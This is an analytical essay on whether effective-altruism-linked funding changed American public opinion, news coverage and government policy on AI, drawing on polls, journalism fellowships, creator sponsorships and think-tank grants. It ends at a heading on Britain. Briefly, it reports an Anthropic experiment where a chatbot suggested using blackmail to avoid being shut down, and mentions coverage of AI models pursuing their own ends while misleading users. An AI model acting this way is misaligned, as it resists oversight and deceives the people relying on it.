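The Pew Research Center, an independent polling organisation, has asked since 2021 how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel. They can answer that they are more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the percentage who were more concerned:

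| Year | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 41 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 43 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 59 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 56 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 52 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 47 |

The first poll had 10,260 respondents. The latest, in late June 2026, had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2026).

Nearly all of the rise came between Pew's December 2022 poll, taken about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and its next poll the following summer. In between, millions of people tried the new chatbots, and open letters came out calling for a pause and warning of extinction. The Pew numbers alone don't show how much of the rise was due to the technology and how much to the letters.

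Other polls from those months suggest that the letters had little direct effect. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that AI Impacts updated until January 2024, includes two relevant pairs of polls. AI Impacts is itself a funded group, but many of the polls it lists are independent.

In January 2023, two months before the pause letter, 36% of respondents to a YouGov poll thought AI programs that write text were bad for society. In May, two months after the letter, 34% did, and the share who thought they were good for society had risen from 13% to 19%. The polls had 1,000 and 1,500 respondents.

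Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in EA, happened to poll adults both before and after the extinction statement. In April, 29% of 2,444 respondents said they worried at least "a fair amount" in daily life about AI's negative effects. In early June, days after the statement, 32% of 2,407 said so. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

After 2023, funding and public concern stopped rising together. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, while Pew's measure of public concern fell from 51% to 50%. The June 2026 poll was too early to show any effect of Coefficient's much larger grants that August.

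The fear of extinction didn't grow either. In May 2023, 61% of 4,415 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought AI could put humanity's future at risk (Reuters, *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say*, 2023). GovTech's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity* gives 58% on a similar question, and its figures match an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults (Ipsos, *Most Americans support government regulation of AI*, 2025). Both times, 67% expected AI to have consequences that people can't control.

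Steady overall concern about AI doesn't prove that the money had no effect. People often get used to a new technology, so concern might have fallen without the campaigns. It fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64 from 2023 to 2026. Among young adults, who are a natural audience for the videos and podcasts that donors pay for, it rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026.

But the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% to 73% in the same two years. McClain and Park also report that young adults largely expect AI to make creativity and human connection harder to find. A video about extinction may have contributed, but these obvious reasons are enough to explain the change without it.

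### What people are afraid of

In May 2023, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to give their reactions to AI in their own words. The most common were that it was frightening or dangerous (16%), that they disliked it or thought it a bad idea (11%), and that they felt concerned or distrustful (8%). These answers are negative but too vague to show whether people had extinction in mind.

Most other pollsters read out a list of dangers. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in October 2026, most Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), causing people to lose the ability to make their own decisions (62%) and increasing economic inequality (54%). Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A list like this reminds people of dangers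 they might not have brought up themselves.

Other polls show a similar order of concerns. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports that in April 2026, 63% of 1,001 registered voters thought AI hurt people's privacy and 56% thought it hurt job creation. YouGov found in April 2023 that at least four other possible causes of human extinction worried more people than AI did.

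More people worry about jobs and hacking than about losing control of AI, but that fear is widespread too, so Matthew Adelstein was only partly right to say that most people's fears aren't the ones the billionaires talk about. In the Associated Press-NORC poll of October 2026, about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, a Fox News poll of 1,004 registered voters around the start of March 2026, found that 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans.

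Monmouth's polls from 2015 and 2023 are a rough test of whether fear of extinction made people worry more about jobs, and they show little sign that it did. Worry about human existence rose 11 points between the two polls, while worry about jobs rose one point and worry about quality of life rose two.

Economic worry also has causes outside AI. In March 2026 Blue Rose Research, the firm of the Democratic pollster David Shor, asked whether people feared that they or someone in their family would lose a job within a year, and 52% did (*AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, 2026). When the question added "because of artificial intelligence", 56% did. Losing a job to AI is only one way of losing a job, so naming AI in the question seems to have raised the number a little, but most of the worry was there without it.

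### Fear far from EA's usual audience

EA groups recruit mostly graduates and spend much of their effort on officials and researchers. If their messages were the main source of public fear about AI, that fear should be strongest among such people. But in 2015, 54% of people with at most a high-school education worried that AI could threaten human existence, compared with 28% of university graduates.

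The fear is also common among conservatives, few of whom are likely to read what effective altruists write. In the May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, about 70% of Donald Trump's 2020 voters and 60% of Joe Biden's thought AI could threaten humanity, according to The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future*. In the Fox News poll of early 2026, very conservative voters (63%) and supporters of Trump's MAGA movement (61%) were among those most worried about AI taking control.

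By October 2026, Democrats seem to have replaced Republicans as the party more worried about extinction from AI. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24% of Republicans. The polls asked different questions, so the switch may be smaller than it looks. Trump had dismissed the danger as a hoax the month before, and a president's statements could easily change more Republicans' minds than grants to think tanks.

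### Why China is more optimistic

Roytburg reports that in the poll Sacks cited, 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweigh its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 gives the same figures, from a survey by the polling company Ipsos, which asked people whether they agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks.

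The rest of the data supports Sacks much less. Only 40% agreed in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands, though both countries have far fewer EA-funded AI groups than the United States. American news and videos reach both countries, so the comparison isn't perfect. But if propaganda aimed at Americans explained their views, Americans should stand out, and they don't. The unusual countries are China, Indonesia (80%) and Thailand (77%).

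The change over time weakens his case further. According to the AI Index, the share rose by four points in the United States between 2022 and 2024, and by eight points in Britain, which probably has more EA-funded AI groups than any country except the United States.

People in China might be more positive about AI for many other reasons. Their government promotes AI and controls the media, and some people may hesitate to criticise an official priority. Ipsos also warns that its online samples in China are more urban, educated and well-off than the population as a whole. Sacks would need to rule out explanations like these before attributing the gap to American donors.

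### How important AI is to voters

People can fear AI without caring much about it when they vote. In a May 2026 poll of 1,500 likely voters in closely fought congressional districts, only 1% chose AI as the issue that should be Congress's top priority (Navigator Research, *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey*, 2026).

Blue Rose Research tracks how important the public considers 39 issues. AI ranked 29th in early 2026, although its importance had grown more than any other issue's over the previous year. In September it climbed to 22nd, about level with crime. Shor, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, said AI's salience had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year.

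That week followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which came two months after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Coefficient's giving had been rising for much longer. If money drove salience directly, salience should not have changed as much in one week as in a year when donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars. Funded groups may have helped spread the news once it broke.

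Even after the jump, AI ranked fairly low. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published in October, 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, which put it 11th of 16 issues, while 84% said the same of the economy. Democratic voters (54%) were much more likely than Republican voters (34%) to call AI very important.

Pew's figure is much higher than Navigator's 1% mainly because the polls asked different questions. Pew let voters call any number of issues very important, while Navigator made them choose one. Someone comparing an old poll with a new one could mistake the same difference in questions for a surge in interest.

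Of voters in Pew's October poll, 61% dislike political leaders who support building data centres nearby, and 8% like such leaders. EA-linked donors mostly fund work on other dangers, so much of the hostility to the AI industry has probably grown without their funding.

### Do the messages change minds?

Experiments are a better test than polls because researchers can show a message to some people, withhold it from others and compare the answers. In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments in the journal PNAS, with about 10,800 participants in total. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate harms or its benefits.

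The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it, which supports the claim that funded messages can amplify a fear. But the headlines didn't reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and people remained much more concerned about those harms than about catastrophe. This is evidence against the claim by critics on the left that talk of extinction crowds out present problems, at least among the public. Officials may respond differently because they have limited time.

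Polls on a six-month pause in some AI development suggest that a message has less effect when people also hear the other side. In early April 2023, YouGov gave 20,810 adults an argument for a pause, and 69% supported it. About a week later, a follow-up of 1,000 people with changed questions found 58% support. Also that month, Rethink Priorities gave respondents arguments for and against a pause on AI research, and 51% supported it. These weren't controlled experiments, but the 18-point gap between the first and last polls is large.

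Support for a pause also seems easier to change than fear of extinction. In both YouGov polls, 46% of people were concerned about AI causing the end of the human race.

Blue Rose has tested more than 1,000 short political videos in surveys since January 2025. Those with a populist message about AI raised support for the Democrats more than videos on other topics did. The example Blue Rose gives of such a video warns of mass unemployment and promises workers a new job, healthcare and protection for their homes, all paid for by companies and billionaires who profit from AI. It doesn't mention extinction. Blue Rose measured support for a party rather than fear of AI, so the tests can't show whether funded videos about extinction work. But a political campaign that wanted to use anger about AI would have good reason to talk about jobs rather than extinction.

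In all of these surveys, people answered soon after seeing the message. A headline can change someone's answer minutes later but have no effect after a month. The money could explain lasting attitudes only if people saw such messages repeatedly or remembered them for a long time.

### Polls that advocates pay for

Some of the best-known polls on AI risk come from groups with a stake in the result, such as Rethink Priorities and the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for caution about AI. AI Impacts warns that Rethink Priorities may have an agenda and may decide whether to release a survey based on its results.

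Their polling methods are fairly ordinary. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), for example, describes an online sample of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, weighted by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. In 2023 AIPI used YouGov, which also runs polls for news organisations. Bias is more likely to come from the choice of questions or from leaving inconvenient results unpublished.

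The 2023 results can be checked against independent polls on similar questions:

| Question | Funded group | Independent pollster |
|---|---|---|
| Should preventing extinction from AI be a global priority? | AIPI 70%, Rethink Priorities 59% | YouGov 55% |
| Support for a pause | AIPI 49%, Rethink Priorities 51% | YouGov 56–58% |
| Support for a federal AI regulator | AIPI 56%, Rethink Priorities 70% | Monmouth University 55% |
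| Concerned about AI rather than excited | AIPI 62% | Pew 52% |

The funded polls aren't consistently more alarming. Both groups found less support for a pause than YouGov did, perhaps because AIPI asked about a "legally enforced" pause and Rethink Priorities included arguments against one. AIPI's 70% on extinction is the figure to be most careful with. It is 15 points higher than YouGov's figure for the same sentence only six weeks earlier, and AIPI asked about that sentence in a survey full of questions on AI's dangers. AIPI also polled only voters, while YouGov polled all adults.

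The gap between AIPI and Pew on concern can be explained by their answer options rather than bias. Pew lets people say that they are equally concerned and excited, and 36% chose that answer in 2023. In AIPI's poll, only 16% were neutral. Emerson College Polling, an independent pollster that also offered a neutral answer, got nearly the same result as AIPI three years later, with 63% of voters more concerned and 14% more excited (*Opposition to data centers growing*, 2026).

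Rethink Priorities also published results suggesting that the public is calm about AI. In April 2023, 71% of its respondents said that in daily life they worried only a little or not at all about AI's effects, and 49% expected AI to do more good than harm. If Rethink Priorities were hiding inconvenient results, it would probably have hidden these.

The wording of a poll often affects its results more than who pays for it. Rethink Priorities found that the median American put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 15%. A few months earlier, the consultancy Public First had asked about the next hundred years, with six answers to choose from, and its median was 1%. Few people have a precise probability in mind, so neither number is reliable on its own.

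Recent advocacy polls on extinction have had fairly similar results to independent ones. In 2026, Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, and Guardrails Action, which campaigns for AI regulation, surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in three states. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reports that between 60% and 65% in each state agreed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's survival. Shor's figure for voters nationally in September was 64%, and the Reuters/Ipsos polls found 58–61% among all adults on a similar question.

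### How large could the effect be?

Donors did not create public concern about AI, because the concern came first, but they could plausibly have amplified it. As a rough guide to how much, the 14-point rise in Pew's figure between 2022 and 2023 represents about 37 million of the roughly 265 million adults in the United States.

The science video that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million views. If we generously assume that every view came from a different American adult, and that one in ten of them became more concerned than excited about AI and stayed that way, the video would have changed 180,000 minds. It would take about 200 such videos, with no overlap in their audiences, to produce the whole rise in concern.

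A shift of one percentage point would take only about 15. Donors have paid for enough videos, podcasts and advertising that an effect of a point or two is believable, and a poll with a two-point margin of error could easily miss it. A much larger effect would have to come through news coverage or politicians, because both reach people who have never seen a funded video.

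## Has the money changed what journalists and online creators say?

EA-linked money has put dozens of reporters into newsrooms and helped pay for videos that millions of people watched. It has certainly added stories about AI's dangers, but no study shows that it changed the overall balance of AI coverage. Existential risk seems to be a fairly small part of that coverage. The surge in stories about extinction in 2023 also came too early for most of this spending to have caused it.

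### How a grant becomes a news story

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is the main link between these donors and established newsrooms. It pays reporters to cover AI at other news organisations. Cillian Crosson, its executive director, started it in 2022. Open Philanthropy made an early grant of $575,000 for its fellowship through Training for Good, another non-profit Crosson had co-founded, and later raised the grant to $999,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good*. The money came from a programme to expand the community working on global catastrophic risks, so Open Philanthropy was open about its reason for funding journalism.

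By November 2026, Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* page listed about $26 million in grants to the center from 11 funders, with 89% of the money from Coefficient Giving and 8% from Jaan Tallinn. Nearly all the money Manifund traced is linked to EA, though some donors on Civic Tech Field Guide's list of the same name, such as the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation, have no obvious link to it.

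According to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page, applicants for the next class take a work test and interview with Tarbell, then with newsrooms. Successful applicants train full-time in AI and journalism over the summer, then work as reporters from September to May, with a possible second year. Tarbell offers $75,000–$120,000, or up to $135,000 for people with at least seven years' experience. *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants* (Roush, 2026) gives the previous class's top rate as $110,000.

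Bloomberg, The Guardian, Time, NBC News and the Los Angeles Times have hosted fellows. The number of fellows rose from seven in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

Tarbell is moving from paying individual reporters to paying newsrooms. It has pledged to spend $10 million on journalism by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). The first grants are $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast with the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and $250,000 for an NPR desk that covers power and influence (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). Tarbell's earlier grants were between $1,000 and $20,000. An editor has much more reason to worry about losing a grant that is large enough to pay for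 a whole desk.

Tarbell also publishes Transformer, which is aimed mainly at decision-makers and had about 6,000 subscribers in 2025. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient as the publication's main funder and says that funders have no part in editorial decisions.

### What the firewalls can't stop

Crosson describes two firewalls, one between donors and Tarbell's work and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms it pays. Tarbell names everyone who gives it more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that fellows answer to the newsroom's editors, citing people familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and The Verge's parent company. Coefficient says it is not involved in coverage decisions.

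In the best-known case, NBC News initially failed to disclose a funding connection. In autumn 2025, a Tarbell fellow at NBC reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. One group in the story, the Future of Life Institute, also funds Tarbell. NBC added a note about the connection only after OpenAI complained privately about who had paid the reporter, though not about the reporting itself.

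Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025), however, describes a $150,000 grant, less than 1% of Tarbell's funding, for a separate programme that supports established journalists. NBC should have disclosed the link from the start, but it is weak evidence that the institute bought the story.

An editorial firewall can stop a donor from ordering an article, but it doesn't affect who gets the job or what they learn in training. The Tarbell Center says it judges applicants on journalistic skill and understanding of AI, "not ideological alignment". But on a fundraising page, it lists journalists' scepticism about transformative AI and its large-scale risks among the reasons that critical stories go unreported. It wants every major newsroom to have a team with a deep understanding of those risks, and it aims to support 10,000 stories by 2030.

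*Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, an advert on EA's online forum, says journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". Critics are right that Tarbell clearly hopes to change what newsrooms cover, though this doesn't oblige fellows to slant their stories.

The field is also small enough for conflicts of interest to arise without anyone planning them. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell in 2025 because its fellows had impressed him when they interviewed him. He found that they had read the research, asked critical questions and made fewer factual errors than most journalists. His testimony about their accuracy is useful, but he was both a source for their stories and a donor to the organisation that paid them.

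Newton's roles overlap in a similar way. Creative Writing News lists him as a judge for Tarbell's smaller reporting grants, and he co-hosts the podcast that received the first large grant. The two programmes are separate, and Roose says Tarbell didn't interfere when Newton worked with it through his newsletter, Platformer.

Tani thinks editors should hesitate before taking reporters from an outside organisation with a point of view, especially when trust in the media is so low. His outlet, Semafor, had a Tarbell fellow for several weeks in 2025 and ended the arrangement before publishing any of the fellow's work. He also credits fellows with scoops, some critical of Anthropic or positive about AI.

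### What the fellows write about

The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. Its examples include chatbots that might encourage eating disorders, leaks of sensitive data, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models and data centres' energy use. Only one example, AI models that pursue their own ends while misleading users, is close to the fear that people will lose control of AI.

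Most of the articles the Examiner reviewed were about subjects other than extinction. Its review better fits the charge that the money adds negative stories about AI of every kind. But the Examiner didn't publish a count or compare the fellows with other AI reporters, who also write about deepfakes and data centres and routinely cover safety and regulation.

A harsher critique, The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, calls Tarbell a "funding pipeline" and calculates that its grants average more than $7,600 per article. An investigation can take months, which may explain the high figure. The average also can't show how the articles would have turned out if someone else had paid for them.

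Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of fellows' work with other AI reporting. In a good one, people would classify articles by fellows and staff reporters from the same newsrooms without knowing who wrote them. It would also check whether each newsroom's total AI coverage changed when a fellow arrived, because some fellows may write stories that a colleague would otherwise have written. A fellow's effect on coverage could be larger in a shrinking newsroom such as NBC's, where major layoffs were announced a month after its fellow started.

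A few reporters can matter a good deal on a specialised beat. Cade Metz alone wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 AI articles in a sample from four American and British outlets over 11 years. A grant can also influence who covers AI long after it runs out, because some fellows stay in journalism. Tarbell said in 2025 that 42% of its full-time alumni had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets. The editor of the newsletter Understanding AI told subscribers in *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom* that he had taken over paying a Tarbell-funded reporter's salary.

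The Examiner also points to The Argument, a centre-left outlet that received $1 million from Open Philanthropy in 2025 and later published a favourable review of a book arguing that AI companies could destroy humanity. But the grant was for journalism on economic growth and progress, and a funder that likes a group of writers will often agree with them on other subjects.

### Paying for an audience

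Spending on online video is newer. In April 2026 the Washington Post reported that AI safety groups had begun recruiting creators. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who founded the non-profit Palisade Research, had decided that there was plenty of research but too few people to explain it to the public.

The conditions attached to the money vary. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for about a dozen experienced creators, requires 60% of their output during those weeks to be about AI's effects on society. Videos about work count as well as videos about catastrophe, and one fellow, Janet Oganah, covers AI mainly through jobs. ControlAI sponsors individual videos. One of its paid collaborations in 2025 got 1.6 million views, nearly as many as the episode it sponsored on the science channel SciShow.

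The Future of Life Institute's programme for creators had funded 30 projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. A full year of spending at that rate would average about $40,000 for each of the 30 projects.

The Post identifies ControlAI's two successes as paid work but doesn't describe how the creators labelled them, so it is hard to judge whether viewers understood who was paying. Sponsorship notices are also limited because each covers only one video, whereas a fellowship may influence what someone posts for months afterwards.

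Sponsors don't necessarily win over the people they pay. Hank Green, who runs SciShow, told the Post that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", although he takes the other side seriously. He had also done unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI hype and with an author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares.

Creators also have their own reasons to frighten people. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail in the paper. The video then reached 10 million views, more than five times as many as the SciShow episode. The Post doesn't report that a donor paid for the video, and the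 new title would have attracted more viewers either way.

Support for films and books is harder to document. The clearest case is the Future of Life Institute's grant to Joseph Gordon-Levitt's media company. *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the threat from superhuman AI, is a weaker example. Its trailer has 5.8 million views and features Ladish prominently, but his appearance isn't evidence that an EA-linked donor paid for the film. Similarly, favourable coverage of the Yudkowsky and Soares book doesn't show who paid for the writing.

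### The industry pays for messages too

AI companies' allies run a larger operation of the same kind. Fortune (2025) reported the launch of Leading the Future, a $100 million network of super PACs backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but must disclose their donors. Two months later the network set up Build American AI to run ads about policy, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). That group is a 501(c)(4), so it doesn't have to name its donors publicly.

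Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Build American AI had about $50 million in cash and was starting an advertising campaign for data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The $50 million is five times what Tarbell has pledged to newsrooms through 2027 and almost twice what Manifund lists for Tarbell since 2022.

The AI industry's money has also paid influencers. The newsletter *The Influence Machine* summarises a WIRED investigation by Taylor Lorenz, which found that a marketing agency was offering lifestyle creators $5,000 a video to talk about China and AI. The agency sent sample scripts, one of which ended with "I'm Team USA!!!", and chose women with left-leaning audiences. Viewers weren't told who was paying. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed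 Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) attacked the campaign as a way to launder industry talking points.

The Future of Life Institute's monthly budget for creators would pay for 20 such videos at $5,000 each. The bigger difference is in the terms, because Frame uses its quota to set the subject creators cover, while Build American AI's agency gave them words to say. Shared scripts and hidden payment are strong evidence of a co-ordinated campaign, and no evidence as direct has emerged about Tarbell or Frame. The Post doesn't report what ControlAI's contracts required, so they could change that comparison.

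Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reports that Build American AI described a mailing list as evidence of grassroots support, although it had built the list mostly through paid adverts. Transformer has an obvious interest here because most of its money comes from Coefficient. But it also criticises Public First Action, a group on the other side, for campaigning against "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor was Anthropic.

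OpenAI also funds journalism. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reports that the company promised the American Journalism Project another $5 million, plus $3 million in technology credits, over two years. An OpenAI executive said such partnerships show that the technology "can benefit society", an aim as explicit as any Tarbell gives its donors. The Washington Post has a content partnership with OpenAI and disclosed it in its report on the creators.

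Some of the money for AI reporting comes from neither side. Humanity AI, the coalition of foundations focused on AI's present effects, gave the Pulitzer Center $500,000 to help journalists cover AI, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*.

### Has the coverage changed?

Researchers measure coverage by collecting articles and sorting them by subject, tone or the kind of risk they mention. Their results suggest that coverage before ChatGPT was mostly favorable rather than alarmed, and treated AI mainly as a business story. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a review of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing".

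There is some evidence that reporting was more critical by 2023. In *Less hype, more drama*, researchers from the universities of Manchester and Groningen studied the New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. They found fascination with ChatGPT but also more nuanced and critical reporting than earlier work had suggested. Comparing the three newspapers would be a useful test of the money's influence, because EA-linked donors pay for far less AI work in the Netherlands and Brazil than in the United States.

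*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) provides the best evidence on specific dangers. It classifies the AI risks discussed in news articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common, and the mix varied between countries. Left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets emphasised different risks and used politicised language about them. Donors could still have influenced both kinds of outlet, but editors' own politics clearly mattered.

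Existential risk also ranked low in a wider sample of news from 27 countries, coming fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental risk. Societal risks came first, followed by legal and rights-related risks, harmful content and cognitive risks.

These results make it hard to argue that donors have filled the news with talk of extinction. They don't show whether extinction's share of coverage has grown, because none of these studies tracks it from before 2023 through to 2026. A subject could go from 1% of stories to 5% and still look minor. *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek et al., 2026) provides a possible baseline, with 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal in the year before generative AI took off. Someone would need to classify later articles from the same papers in the same way.

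Neither Tarbell nor the Future of Life Institute's programme for creators can have caused the increase in extinction stories in 2023. Tarbell was about a year old then and had only seven fellows the year after, and the institute's programme started in 2025. Funded groups did organise the two open letters of 2023, so if the money affected coverage that year, it was mostly by giving reporters an event to cover.

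### Would newsrooms cover it anyway?

Newsrooms had good reason to cover the extinction statement, whoever organised it, because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed it. So had Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI methods who had just left Google and later shared a Nobel Prize in physics. Reporters who cover AI also rely heavily on companies for stories, which is one reason AI coverage was so positive for so long. This reliance would also lead them to report companies' warnings once companies began issuing them.

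ControlAI's experience supports this explanation, since its message reached a large audience only through creators people already followed. Donors can pay for access to a trusted speaker much more easily than they can create one. Creators can also draw on AI companies' research, which donors don't have to commission. At a Frame event in Berkeley, speakers advised creators to look for video ideas in research papers, including those from the AI companies they want governments to regulate.

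The money still matters when famous people give the warning, because reporters need someone to explain it and funded groups have researchers ready to do so. Nirit Weiss-Blatt complains in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that when she looked for reporting on this network, journalists rarely mentioned Moskovitz, Tallinn or Bankman-Fried. That is less true since the stories about Tarbell and the administration's attacks on EA, but her point still applies to everyday reporting. An article that quotes researchers from three think tanks can seem to offer three independent opinions when one donor provides most of the funding for all three.

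## Has the money changed what governments do?

EA-linked grants have bought a good deal of access to governments, though they have changed policy much less. They paid for staff in Congress and for several of the people who advised the British government in 2023, and they probably helped shape what both countries did that year. But Congress has passed no binding safety rules for the most powerful AI models, and Donald Trump revoked the main American measure on his first day back in office.

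Critics have good evidence that funded people gain access to government through jobs, meetings and hearings. They have much weaker evidence that any decision would have gone differently without those people.

### Fellows in Congress

The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays people who know about technology to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became Horizon's first group of fellows. Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* drew wide attention to the programme. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay such salaries, and other groups, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, fund technology fellows in Congress.

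More than a dozen Horizon fellows were working on AI by then. Three senators leading on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley had just proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI. Other current and former fellows were at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and on two committees that would handle AI bills.

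That is a lot of access for about $3 million. The fellows' work varied by office. Senator Todd Young's fellow worked mainly on biotechnology and had little to do with AI policy, according to his spokesperson. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law that supports chipmaking and research. Blumenthal's spokesperson wouldn't say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Offices have reason to play down a fellow's role, and Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that fellows would be "drafting legislation".

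Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship has no particular policy goals, doesn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk and doesn't direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. But in a document last updated in August 2022, it wrote that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, and also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Both statements can be true, and a programme that attracts people who share a funder's interests can tilt the advice an office receives without anyone instructing them.

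Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thinks fellows shouldn't work on subjects where their funder has policy interests, whether or not any fellow has ever changed a bill. Zwetsloot counters that Congress has too few technical staff of its own and needs some so that company lobbyists don't overpower it. The shortage also explains why the programme spread so easily, because a senator who wants to write an AI bill and has nobody who understands AI will usually take a free expert.

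Critics worried most that extinction risk would draw Congress's attention away from AI's current harms. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights, said people in Washington feel they get "one shot" at a technology before Congress loses interest. If so, a hearing about extinction could take the place of one about biased algorithms, even though experiments suggest that ordinary people can worry about both. Congress passed neither the licensing plan nor a broad law on AI's current harms, so the fellows can't have won the competition for its attention in any lasting way.

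### RAND and the Biden order

Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on AI risk and $10 million in May for biosecurity. On 19 April a RAND scientist, Jeff Alstott, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group. He wrote that it was "not a RAND report" and that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked the email's recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he made that request because the document wasn't final.

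Alstott testified to a Senate panel that September, and Senator Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, recommended licensing to a House committee. RAND told Politico that its rules prevent any funder from influencing its conclusions and that the $15 million had no bearing on its recommendations.

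The dates give RAND some support, because a plan that had reached 40 staffers by mid-April was probably under way before that month's grant could pay for much. Alstott and Matheny had both worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, and Matheny was well known in EA. Open Philanthropy seems more likely to have chosen people who already agreed with it than to have changed their minds, though its money could still have let them do far more.

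The clearest sign of an effect is President Biden's executive order on AI. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had played a key part in drafting it, including its reporting requirements for the most powerful models. The order instructed companies to test such models for safety and share the results with the government before release. Biden's officials might have issued a similar order anyway, since they had their own reasons to act a year after ChatGPT and knew Matheny as a former colleague. But a funded group worked on the text of this policy, and no one has shown that Horizon did the same.

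Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that Matheny founded, received a larger grant than RAND. Open Philanthropy gave it $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, which together made up almost all its funding. The centre says it has complete independence in its research and recommendations, and some of its researchers have concentrated on AI's present harms.

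### Britain's turn in 2023

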